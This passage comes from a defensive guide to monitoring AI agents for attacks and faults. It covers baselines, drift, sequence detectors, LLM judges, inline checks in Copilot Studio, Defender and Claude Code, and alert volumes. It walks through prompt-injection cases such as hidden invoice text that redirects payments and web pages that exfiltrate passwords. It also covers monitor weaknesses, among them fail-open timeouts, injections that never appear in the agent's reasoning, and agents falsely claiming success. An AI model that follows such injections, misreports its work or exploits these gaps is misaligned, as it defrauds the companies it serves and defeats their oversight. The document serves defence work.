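A company can shorten this period by running the old and new versions on the same set of saved requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift for this purpose, which is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

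```
D = P(outcome of old version ≠ outcome of new version)
```

If the two versions reach different outcomes on 14 of 200 saved invoices, D is 0.07, and a reviewer can inspect those 14. The change may be an improvement. According to the paper, the measure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions draft a payment but the new one enters the wrong account number, the invoice counts as unchanged. The company would also have to compare the payee and amount. The tool calls from these test runs could also serve as a provisional baseline for the new version, although the saved invoices may not be typical of next month's.

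Asking the new version about its rules would be a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes asking an agent about its commitment to a policy and then comparing the answer with what it does. A test that records only the answer may miss a change in behaviour. For example, the new invoice agent may still say it will never pay an unverified account while checking fewer accounts.

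Resets can also miss a change that the provider makes to a model. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour may shift under the same public name. The company's version number doesn't change, so nothing triggers the reset. An analyst could look for the same shift across every agent that uses the model. If twelve unrelated agents start making longer calls on the same night, a model update is a more likely explanation than twelve separate attacks. She should still check, because something else the agents share, such as a compromised tool, could have the same effect.

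### Attacks during the learning period

The need for a learning period predates AI agents. Red Canary's *Why am I not seeing alerts for my Defender for Identity* describes a 30-day learning period in a Microsoft product that monitors company networks. Customers can turn the period off, but doing so lowers the quality of the alerts.

Microsoft Entra has a similar feature for agents, called Learning Mode. Since the June revision, the documentation has described Learning Mode as suppressing behavioural alerts for agents without enough history, and again after periods of inactivity. A separate detection is meant to catch malicious behaviour early in an agent's life. The description doesn't cover how that detection works, how many attacks it catches or how long Learning Mode lasts.

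The second use of Learning Mode is more worrying, because an abandoned agent with valid credentials is useful to an attacker, and sudden activity after a long silence may be the best sign that someone has taken it over. Google has detections for dormant accounts that become active. In Entra, the same activity could suppress the behavioural alerts, leaving the separate detection to catch the attacker. A company can reduce this risk by disabling unused agents.

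An attack during the learning period can also make later attacks look normal. Suppose the invoice agent makes 240 reads a day on 27 of its first 30 days, but an attacker uses it to make 1,000 a day on the other three. The mean rises to 316 and the standard deviation to about 229. Another day with 1,000 reads then scores only about 3, when it would have scored 38 against a clean baseline with a standard deviation of 20.

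The median (the middle value when the days are sorted by value) would work better here than the mean, because three bad days out of 30 barely change it. The analyst would also need a measure of spread that ignores extreme days. But no choice of average will expose an agent that has read the payroll database every night since launch.

### Slow drift

To keep up with legitimate changes, many baselines use a rolling window, which drops the oldest day whenever it adds a new one. This lets a gradual change pass unnoticed. If the invoice agent makes two more reads each working day than the day before, its daily count will rise from 240 to 440 in 100 working days. Each day's count is about 31 above the average of the previous 30 days, but the trend also raises the standard deviation in that window to about 26, so the typical score stays near 1.2. A baseline frozen at the start would give the final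 day a score of 10.

It makes sense to keep both the rolling baseline, which can catch sudden changes, and the frozen one, which can show how far the agent's behaviour has changed since someone last approved it. Measuring reads per invoice would keep ordinary business growth from triggering alerts against the frozen baseline.

It is unclear how often agents drift like this in practice. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulated 847 workflows and reports that detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and accelerated over time. By 500 interactions, it had affected 53.2% of financial analysis systems and 31.8% of enterprise automation systems. These results are a reason to measure drift in real agents, but they depend on the simulation's assumptions about agents, so a company can't treat them as expected rates in production.

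An agent's memory is one possible cause. If the invoice agent saves a note from a poisoned email saying that a supplier has changed banks, it may use the new account in every later run. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes tracing such changes to particular memories by comparing paired continuations of a run to estimate a memory's effect on the agent's next action. It counts the action as changed if the agent chooses a different tool, gives it different arguments or organises its calls differently. A changed account number would show up mainly in the arguments. Tracing the change to a memory is more informative than a rising z-score because it identifies the note to delete.

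### Fixed rules from a remit

Some of these problems disappear if the company checks the agent against what it is supposed to do instead of what it usually does. A remit is a written statement of an agent's job, its permitted tools and data, and what it must not do. From the invoice agent's remit, a security team could write rules such as these:

- The agent never reads the HR or payroll database.
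- It never changes a supplier's bank details and drafts a payment to that supplier in the same run.
- It reads no more than 100 invoice records for each invoice it handles.

These rules work on the agent's first day and don't change when the model does. The first rule would catch the nightly payroll reads that a baseline would treat as normal. The second rule would catch the hijacked run if the agent changed the supplier's record before paying, but not if it only put a different account number in the draft.

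Fixed rules catch only what their author thought of, and a limit can be set too high. An agent that usually reads 12 records for each invoice could read 90 without breaking the third rule. Comparing the agent's activity with its baseline would reveal the increase, so the company should use both fixed rules and a baseline.

A general assistant is hard to cover with either method. Its remit may be as broad as helping staff with office work, which rules out very few actions, and its tasks vary so much that its baseline is loose. If the company splits the assistant into separate agents for email, reports and invoices, each with its own agent identity, it can write a narrower remit for each one and learn a baseline tight enough to be useful.

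## Judging whole sequences of actions

An agent can do harm even when it has permission for every step it takes. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls `read_file` and then `send_email`. The invoice agent may have good reason to do both, such as reading a supplier's record and then emailing that supplier about a missing purchase order number. If it instead reads the whole supplier list and emails it to an address it found in an invoice, it uses the same kinds of tool in the same order, so step-to-step probabilities would look normal. To notice the leak, an analyst has to follow the data from the first call into the second and compare the result with what the clerk asked for.

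Sometimes the fault is in the order of the calls. If the agent drafts a payment before looking up the purchase order, it has made all its usual calls, but the lookup comes too late to stop a wrong payment.

### Learning a workflow from normal runs

*TraceAegis*, published in October 2025, describes a system that learns an agent's workflow from normal runs and flags runs that deviate from it. The system needs only the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and outputs. A company can collect these at a gateway between the agent and its tools, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

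The software first sorts the tools into levels. A tool's starting level is the earliest position it occupies in any normal run. The software then adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs, and tools that can swap places end up on the same level. Suppose the invoice agent checks both the purchase order and the supplier's contract before drafting a payment, in either order:

```
Level 1   read_mailbox
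Level 2   find_supplier
Level 3   query_invoices     query_contracts
Level 4   draft_payment
```

Next, the software splits each run into shorter paths with one tool from each level. A run that uses all five tools becomes two paths, one through `query_invoices` and one through `query_contracts`. Both orders produce the same two paths, so the software treats them as the same work.

A language model then writes a rule for each kind of path. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent suggests an orthopaedic specialist after recording knee pain in one run and arm pain in another. The model merges the two runs into one rule, under which either symptom can lead to that suggestion.

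The software flags a new run if any of its paths has never occurred before. If all the paths are familiar, a language model compares the details of the run with the rules and flags any mismatch.

The first check would catch the hijacked invoice run that changes a supplier's record before paying, as long as no normal run had done so. The second check might miss a run that changes only the account number in the draft. Under the published prompt, two sets of conditions match if any item in one resembles an item in the other. If the conditions for a payment were the supplier's name and account number, the right name could be enough for a match. Comparing account numbers exactly, with ordinary code, would be safer.

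The method works less well for agents that often retrace their steps. If the invoice agent sometimes goes back to the supplier database after checking the purchase order, the algorithm puts both tools on the same level and ignores their order. An agent that does this often would have few levels, and so few ways to break the order. The method also keeps every relationship it has learned, so if the learning data includes a malicious run, undoing its effect means rebuilding the hierarchy.

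### TraceAegis on two test agents and a red-team exercise

The researchers built two agents for their benchmark, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that routes purchase requests through a company. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed a path that never occurs in normal work, such as the clinic agent searching the disk for sensitive files. The other half followed a normal path but with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

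The results depended heavily on which language model did the comparing. The false alarms below are calculated from the published scores, which imply about 300 normal runs in each test:

| Language model in TraceAegis | Clinic: caught, of 300 | Clinic: false alarms | Procurement: caught, of 300 | Procurement: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 280 | 108 | 214 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 291 | 23 | 280 | 18 |
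| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 282 | 47 | 259 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 290 | about 25 | 279 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 289 | 10 | 280 | 21 |

Without the levels and rules, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 233 abnormal clinic runs and 227 abnormal procurement runs. Most of the improvement came from the levels. On the clinic agent, removing the levels cut DeepSeek-V3's F1 score from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the rules cut it only to 0.908. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of abnormal runs caught).

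On the procurement agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar paths, whichever model it used. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs that followed familiar paths but had wrong content. An invoice attack that changes only an account number belongs to this harder group.

Even the best false-alarm rate on the clinic agent, 10 in 300, would be a burden in production. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 normal runs a day would trigger about 33 false alarms.

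The paper also describes a red-team exercise in which a technology company's testers attacked one of its agents, which searches code for vulnerabilities, in an authorised sandbox. They hid instructions in a configuration file, and when the agent fetched the file, it wrote its report before running the checks the report should have been based on. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, or 94.3%. The researchers also identified 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses.

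This is better evidence than the benchmark because the agent was doing a real job. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the exercise, and the agent followed a largely fixed five-stage workflow, which is probably the easiest kind to learn.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

In *TrajAD*, published in February 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to identify whether a run went wrong and, if so, at which step it first did. The detector reads the task and then, for each step, the agent's written thought, its action and the result. If it finds a fault, the software can return the agent to the state before the faulty step, so the agent doesn't have to start again.

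The study is about mistakes more than attacks, and it covers three kinds:

- In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or makes a wrong tool call. The invoice agent might look up the wrong supplier.
- In an inefficient run, the agent finishes the job but wastes steps, for example by looking up the same supplier six times.
- In an unwarranted continuation, the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already done. It might draft a payment after the database has shown that the invoice is paid.

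The researchers started with 37,625 successful runs from AgentBank, a public collection that covers mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and tasks in physical or simulated environments. A language model checked the logic of these runs and kept 34,436. The researchers then changed one step in each run, for example by replacing a correct argument with a wrong one, and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the mistake had really happened. Because they had introduced the mistake themselves, they already knew where it was. This produced 31,742 usable faulty runs, which they paired with the originals to make a dataset of 63,484 runs. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of cases and the labelled location in 94.5%.

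The researchers used this data to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with general-purpose models that had no such training:

| Model | Detection (macro-F1) | Right step, with a matching description |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.7% | 3.3% |

The last column probably exaggerates TrajAD's lead. To score, a model had to give the right step number and describe the error in words that partly matched the reference text, which favours a model trained on that text. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models in early trials scored up to 71.5% for location, often by guessing the number without finding the error. However, the software needs only the step number to roll the agent back.

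The comparison also leaves out large models. It shows that training helps a small model, but a frontier model might do much better than the four in the table. More training data didn't always help either, since a version of TrajAD trained on 50,000 examples located 61.0% of the faults, more than the version trained on the full set.

The paper describes returning an agent to an earlier step but doesn't measure how often this fixes a run. It also tested complete runs, while a monitor in production would have to judge runs still in progress. If the invoice agent has already sent an email, going back won't unsend it. If white text in an invoice caused the mistake, the agent may return to a point after it read the text and make the same mistake again.

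### Text matters more than order in one large test

Later work in 2026 casts some doubt on the value of modelling the order of steps. Zavrak represented each session as a graph whose links showed the order of tool calls and the data passing between them, then tested whether the graph improved detection. Zavrak measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

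On the RAS-Eval dataset, a detector that used only metadata scored 0.64. The best graph-based detector that used the text of the tools' arguments and responses scored 0.917. But a standard classifier that pooled the text from all the calls and ignored their order scored 0.975.

Most attacks in this dataset altered what went into or came out of a tool without changing which tools the agent called, which explains much of the result. The order of actions should matter more for attacks like the one in the red-team exercise. Still, the finding is a good reason to store content, at least for agents that handle money. Even with the text, the graph-based detector caught just 21 of 57 attacks that changed only a tool's arguments, such as an account number.

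*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) comes closer to production conditions, covering 2,823 runs from 25 datasets, including 770 in which live agents used real tools. Its monitors use signals such as tool calls, timings and the model's confidence in its own words, without calling a second language model. The paper compares a monitor that follows a run over time with a simple statistical one that needs a fiftieth of the resources. The first monitor's advantage depended on how long the run continued after the failure began, so it may not justify the extra resources for an invoice run that lasts 13 seconds. The paper also reports that the monitoring covers some kinds of failure poorly.

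### Asking a language model to judge a run

A company can also give the trace to a language model and ask whether anything is wrong. This needs no history, so it works on an agent's first day. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) tested five such judges on 5,219 recorded runs from four benchmarks. Each judge received the user's request, the available context labelled with its source, and every action and result in order.

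The four general-purpose judges are prompted to assess separately whether the agent stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it did anything unsafe, even at the user's request. Each judge has to identify the strongest evidence on each side and distinguish an agent that only read a malicious instruction from one that acted on it, so a run in which the invoice agent ignored the white text should count as safe. The judge then gives a score from 1 (clearly authorised and safe) to 5 (severe, deliberate, repeated or realised harm). Wang and Gao treated scores of 3 or more as unsafe.

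The fifth judge, JEV, is a model that answers fixed questions with scores and probabilities and writes no explanation. Precision and recall below are averages over the four benchmarks:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Runs with a valid answer | Median time | Cost per 1,000 valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 77.1% | 79.2% | 95.5% | 1.0 s | $0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.9% | 64.1% | 94.4% | 33.3 s | $14.89 |
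| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.6% | 75.6% | 99.9% | 8.3 s | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.3% | 49.4% | 58.8% | 35.9 s | $8.36 |
| Qwen3-Next | 92.0% | 37.2% | 94.4% | 28.7 s | $4.89 |

GLM-5.2 would typically take longer to judge the invoice run than the agent takes to finish it. At 10,000 runs a day, it would cost a company about $149 a day, compared with $2 for JEV. Some systems therefore run a cheap check first and use the expensive one only on suspicious runs.

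#### How judges fail

Judges sometimes fail to give a valid answer, and measuring accuracy only on valid answers can make a judge look better than it is. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 98.7% of its valid answers, but it gave valid answers for only 151 of 500 runs, including just 16 of the 250 unsafe ones. A company should treat a run without a valid answer as unreviewed.

The two judges, GLM-5.2 and JEV, also struggle with the kind of run that makes sequence checks necessary. On MCPHunt, one of the benchmarks, which tests whether an agent carries data such as passwords from one system into another, GLM-5.2 caught only 31.2% of the unsafe runs it judged. JEV caught 69.1%, but almost half of its alerts were false. Both judges had lower F1 scores on runs of more than 16 steps than on runs of 5 to 8 steps. This may be due as much to the benchmark as to length, since nearly all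 the long runs came from MCPHunt.

The agreement rate between two methods can also be misleading. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a language model's judgements with a formal check of whether a trace supported the agent's answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the language model accepted only 6.4% of answers and the formal check 20.9%, so accepting answers at random at those rates would produce about 75% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement.

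An agent's claims about its own work may also mislead judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied runs in which an agent claimed success but had failed. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a small trained detector found 72% of these false successes, while the best language-model judge found 13%. The detector took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds. However, half of the detector's flags were false alarms, and the judge caught some failures that the detector missed.

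The order in which two runs are presented can affect which one a judge prefers. In one training run in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge preferred the run shown first in about 60% of comparisons. An analyst who asks a model to compare today's invoice run with last month's should therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

The judge also reads whatever the attacker wrote. Wang and Gao prompt the judge to treat the context as evidence, not as new instructions, but they don't report how often text in a trace misled it anyway.

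### Written reasoning as an extra signal

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the hijacked invoice agent wrote "the invoice says to update the bank details first", an analyst would know why the supplier's record had changed. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* reports that a judge was better at working out an agent's intent when it could read the agent's reasoning.

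Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that models often rely on a cue, which can be a prompt injection, without mentioning it in their reasoning. The invoice agent could follow the white text and write only that it was preparing a payment. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) adds that successful monitoring depends on both what the reasoning reveals and which model reads it, so a company that replaces its judge may catch different problems.

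The agent's written reasoning may also be unavailable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring it, one of which is that the reasoning exists and the model needs it for complex work. Some experimental models reason in internal numerical states and leave no text. Even when a model writes its reasoning down, the company's trace may not include it. TrajAD expects the agent's thoughts as input, so it would be harder to use on such a trace than TraceAegis, which needs only the tool calls.

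Written reasoning may also be becoming a weaker signal. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitors were substantially less able to use the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than that of earlier models. OpenAI also said the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it had told the model to try. A security team can still use written reasoning to explain an alert, but it shouldn't clear a suspicious payment just because the reasoning looks fine.

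### Why benchmark scores may not carry over

A detector can score well by recognising tasks instead of attacks. Zavrak's metadata detector scored 0.898 when the RAS-Eval sessions were split at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but its score fell to 0.64 when the test contained only new tasks. A company could make the same mistake by training and testing a detector on different invoices from the same suppliers.

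Results also vary between datasets. On ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, Zavrak's best classifier scored 0.784 even after training on other sessions from the same dataset. It caught 61% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of normal sessions. Zavrak also cites another group's detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data.

Liu and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training TrajAD on four subject areas and testing it on a fifth, which covered tasks in physical or simulated surroundings. It detected faults almost as well as a version trained on all five areas, but the share of faults it located correctly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The detection result is encouraging, but the same method produced the faults in all five areas, and real faults may look different. Moving from one company's agents to another's would probably be a harder test.

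A detector could also misjudge traces from a platform it wasn't trained on, even if the data contains no errors. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) concluded that records with the same structure don't necessarily have the same meaning.

The mix of runs is unrealistic too. Half the runs in TrajAD's dataset are faulty, and RAS-Eval has about six attacked sessions for every normal one. In production nearly all runs are normal, so a much larger share of a detector's alerts would be false than in these tests. RAS-Eval's attacked sessions also all came from a single model, while its normal ones came from eight.

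None of these studies tested a detector on months of a company's ordinary logs, which fits a wider pattern in research on agent security. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on the subject from 2023 to 2025 and rated their real-world applicability at 2.9 out of 5 on average, the lowest of its four quality scores. Only 4.7% of the papers dealt mainly with weaknesses in what agents do, such as the misuse of tools.

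A company can run a more relevant test on its own traces. It could train a detector on runs for some suppliers and test it on runs for others, after changing the account number in a few of the test runs and reversing two steps in a few more. Altered runs should be rare, so that the false alarms resemble those in an ordinary week.

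## Blocking, alerting and false alarms

An inline check examines an agent's action, such as paying an invoice, before it happens and can block it. Offline detection analyses logs afterwards, so it can only raise an alert or limit what the agent does next.

An inline check usually has to decide within a second or so, and its mistakes interrupt someone's work. Offline detection can compare a run with months of history, but the hijacked invoice run takes about 13 seconds and the alert may arrive hours later. Inline checks therefore suit actions that are hard to undo best, such as payments, outgoing emails and deletions. Offline detection is better for gradual changes, such as an agent reading two more records every day, because no single action looks wrong.

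A company can combine overnight analysis with inline checks. Each night, it could compile a list of every account number it has ever paid, and an inline check could then look up each new payment's account number in that list within milliseconds.

### Copilot Studio's check before each tool call

Copilot Studio lets a company connect a security service that approves or blocks each tool call. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or something the company builds itself. Microsoft still labels its documentation for this feature as prerelease, so details may change. For an invoice agent, the check works like this:

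1. The agent chooses a tool, such as `draft_payment`.
2. Before running it, Copilot Studio sends a request to the security service. The request contains the clerk's latest prompt, recent chat history, the results of earlier tools, the agent's reason for choosing this tool, and the values it is about to pass. It also identifies the agent, the user and the conversation.
3. The service replies with "allow" or "block" and can add a reason.
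4. If the answer is "allow", the tool runs and the clerk notices nothing. If it is "block", the agent stops and tells her that it has blocked her message.

Microsoft gives developers the example of a user who tells an agent to email a customer. The agent puts the customer's address in the "to" field, but the "bcc" field contains an attacker's address. The service blocks the call and names the suspicious field in its reply.

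The same request could expose a hijacked invoice run in which only the account number in the draft is wrong. The request contains both the supplier record that `find_supplier` returned and the account number that the agent is about to pay. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the two and block a mismatch. The check would miss the fraud if the agent had changed the supplier's record in an earlier run, because both numbers would then be the attacker's.

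Some products use only part of this information. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the company's service receives the whole request but analyses only the tool's name and inputs. It could apply a rule about the "bcc" address, but it couldn't detect that an account number differs from the supplier's record. Because Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block", a CrowdStrike rule that would normally remove sensitive text from a request instead reports the text and lets the call go ahead.

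The check covers only agents that use generative orchestration, Microsoft's term for agents choosing their own tools at runtime. Copilot Studio skips it for classic agents, which follow conversation flows written in advance.

#### When no answer arrives in time

The security service has one second to reply. The invoice run makes four tool calls, so the checks could delay it by up to four seconds. The one-second limit also rules out most of the language-model judges that Wang and Gao tested, since only JEV typically answered in about a second.

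By default, Copilot Studio fails open, meaning it runs the tool if no answer arrives. An administrator can make it fail closed by selecting "Block the query" instead.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether this setting applies to late replies. The setting's description covers both errors and late replies, but a note on the same page says that the agent proceeds if it receives no decision within one second. Microsoft's guidance for developers and its announcement of the preview both match the note. CrowdStrike, however, says that a late reply follows the administrator's setting. Microsoft may have added the setting later without updating the note. An administrator can check whether the setting applies to late replies by connecting a test service that waits two seconds before answering "block".

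Failing open lets agents keep processing invoices during an outage, but it removes the check, and an attacker who slowed the service down could exploit this. If the check fails closed and the service goes down at month-end, every agent that relies on the service stops at its first tool call. Administrators configure the check separately for each environment or group of environments, so a company could let it fail closed for agents that make payments and open for the rest.

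#### Defender and the invoice mailbox

Microsoft illustrates Defender's version of the check with an agent that processes every email sent to an invoice mailbox. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions telling the agent to search its reference documents for sensitive information and email it to the attacker. Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends Defender the search terms and the context from the email, and Defender blocks the search. The agent's activity history records the block, and the security team receives an informational alert.

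Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rate with this example. The example is also easier to detect than a changed account number, because an agent processing an invoice has no reason to search for unrelated information, while paying an invoice always involves an account number.

Blocking can work while alerting fails. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender keeps blocking suspicious tool calls when the "Microsoft 365" connector is off, but no alerts about them appear in its portal. An attacker could then send the agent invoices containing malicious instructions every day until one got through, without the security team knowing about the attempts.

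### Defender's hooks for coding agents

Coding agents often run on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions, so Copilot Studio's check doesn't cover them. Defender for Endpoint inspects them through hooks, which are points where an agent's software lets another program examine what it is doing. Microsoft offers this as a preview for Claude Code and for GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent.

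| Hook | What Defender inspects | What a block can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The text that the developer submits | The agent acting on malicious text that the developer pasted in |
| Before a tool call | The tool call that the agent is about to make | The tool running |
| After a tool call | What the tool returned | The agent acting on instructions in the result, though the tool has already run |

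In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a documentation page. The page contains hidden instructions to read a local settings file, of a kind that often holds passwords, and post the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instructions in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves the computer.

A hook after `read_mailbox` could catch the white text in an invoice the same way. Copilot Studio has no such step in its external check, but it does send the text with the next tool call, as part of the earlier results.

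Administrators can set Defender to block an action, audit it (raise an alert but let it continue) or do nothing. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, which lets a company count the false alarms before they interrupt anyone. The scans look for prompt injection, so they aren't designed to catch an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake.

### Claude Code's own classifier

Claude Code also has a built-in inline check called auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow actions that the developer would otherwise have to approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read files and edit the project's own files without the classifier's approval, but needs it for most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

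The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes the tools' results, so malicious text in a document never reaches the classifier. A separate scan examines those results and warns the agent if it finds suspicious instructions.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. In an invoice agent with this design, the classifier would receive the clerk's request to pay an invoice and a payment to some account number, but nothing showing whether the number came from the supplier's record or from white text. Copilot Studio's request contains that information, but a language model that reads it also reads whatever the attacker wrote. Ordinary code that compares the account numbers avoids this problem.

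When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do. If it is running without anyone to ask, it ends the process.

### After an offline alert

If the alert arrives after the payment, the company can still stop the agent from doing more harm:

| Response | When it takes effect | What it may not stop |
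|---|---|---|
| Risk-based access block | At the next sign-in or token request | An agent that already has a valid token |
| Token revocation | At once in systems that check for it; elsewhere, when the token expires | The current token in systems that don't check |
| Removing the payment tool | Once the agent's software applies the change | Other misuse, such as emailing data to outsiders |
| Suspending the agent | As soon as its software stops | An attacker who has copied its token |

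With a risk-based access block, the company's directory automatically stops an account from signing in when its risk level rises above a threshold. The block can't take effect until the risk level changes, and Entra's offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear.

Blocking the sign-in may also leave the agent running for a while. After signing in, an agent holds an access token, a temporary pass that it presents to the mailbox and the accounting system. Many systems accept the token until it expires, often about an hour later, without checking the directory again. In an hour, the invoice agent could process about 270 invoices. A company that needs to stop an agent immediately should therefore shut down the agent's software as well as revoke its tokens.

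Meanwhile, an analyst has to work out what happened. For a suspicious payment, she could compare the account number with older invoices and phone the supplier on a number already on file. If the payment is fraudulent, the bank may be able to recall it, but a recall becomes less likely with every hour the alert sits in a queue.

It makes sense to automate narrow responses that are easy to reverse, such as holding one payment, but to have a person decide whether to suspend an agent that a whole department relies on. Most alerts are false, and an attacker who learned how to trigger an automatic suspension could use it to stop the company from paying its bills.

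### Why most alerts are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether a detector is useful. The same argument applies to agents.

Suppose a company's agents have 3,000,000 interactions a day and 30 of them are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

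```
true alerts   = 30 × 0.99          ≈ 30
false alarms  = 2,999,970 × 0.01   ≈ 30,000
share real    = 30 / 30,030        ≈ 1 in 1,000
```

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the company needs about 2,500 hours of work a day, or more than 300 full-time analysts, to find 30 harmful interactions.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add less than one true alert a day. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 27,000 false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, the company can have only about 30 false alarms a day:

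```
false-positive rate = 29.7 / 2,999,970 ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000
```

That is one thousandth of the original rate. The company would then get about 60 alerts a day, which one person could review in five hours.

Axelsson's example was a small computer network that had 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would be wrong in about a third of its alerts. He also doubted that people would keep responding if half the alarms were false. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would no longer trust an alarm that was wrong that often, but he knew of no similar experiments in computer security.

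#### People who approve every prompt

A recent experiment with a coding agent supports Axelsson's concern. In the study, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or refused an agent's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

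The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a clerk who pays real invoices. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Still, the decline over a session is a reason not to treat approval as a strong check when a clerk approves 200 payments a day and nearly all of them are fine.

A false alarm is more disruptive when a person has to review it. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, a company with 3 million such calls a day would send an analyst about 12,000 false alarms daily if she had to review every block. In Claude Code, the agent usually just retries once after a false alarm, and nobody has to review it. A higher false-positive rate is therefore acceptable for an inline check than for a system that alerts people, as long as the agent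 has another safe way to finish the job.

### Codenotary's 210,000 flags a day

Public figures for alert volume are rare. Codenotary says its AgentMon product monitors more than 3 million agent interactions a day across its customers and flags about 7% of them, or roughly 210,000.

Codenotary doesn't give the product's precision, so outsiders can't tell how many of these flags point to real problems. If only 30 interactions a day were harmful, as in the example above, at most one flag in 7,000 would point to a harmful one.

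The comparison is probably too harsh, because Codenotary flags much more than attacks, including exposed passwords, breaches of company policy, excessive token use and abnormal retries. An invoice agent that looks up the same supplier 40 times has a fault, but a developer should fix it, not a security analyst. The 7% is therefore evidence of how many alerts such a product can produce, not of the share of agent activity that is dangerous.

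The number of flags may also have grown. *Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security* (Salivio, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Codenotary claimed more than 5 million interactions a day. At the same rate, 5 million interactions would produce 350,000 flags a day.

### Getting more real alerts from the same detector

A company can raise the share of its alerts that are real by running its detector where harm is more common. Suppose 2,000 of its 3,000,000 daily interactions involve new bank details, and 20 of the 30 harmful ones are among them. If it runs the same detector on only those 2,000, it gets about 20 true alerts and 20 false alarms, so half the alerts are real even though the detector hasn't improved. The company still needs another way to catch the other ten harmful interactions.

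A monitoring system can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond, because responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

A simple version alerts only when two detectors flag the same interaction. If both were as accurate as the one above and made independent mistakes, the company would get about 29 true alerts and 300 false alarms, so about one alert in 11 would be real. In practice, their mistakes would overlap, because a busy month-end could trigger both. Waiting for a second flag would also give an attacker more time, so this approach suits slow data collection better than payments.

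### A cheap check on everything, a costly check on a few

Running a capable language model over 3 million interactions a day is expensive. A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to work on object detection in images from 2001, in which a cheap layer quickly rejected most of the negative examples. The average cost of a check is:

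```
cost = cheap check + share passed on × expensive check
```

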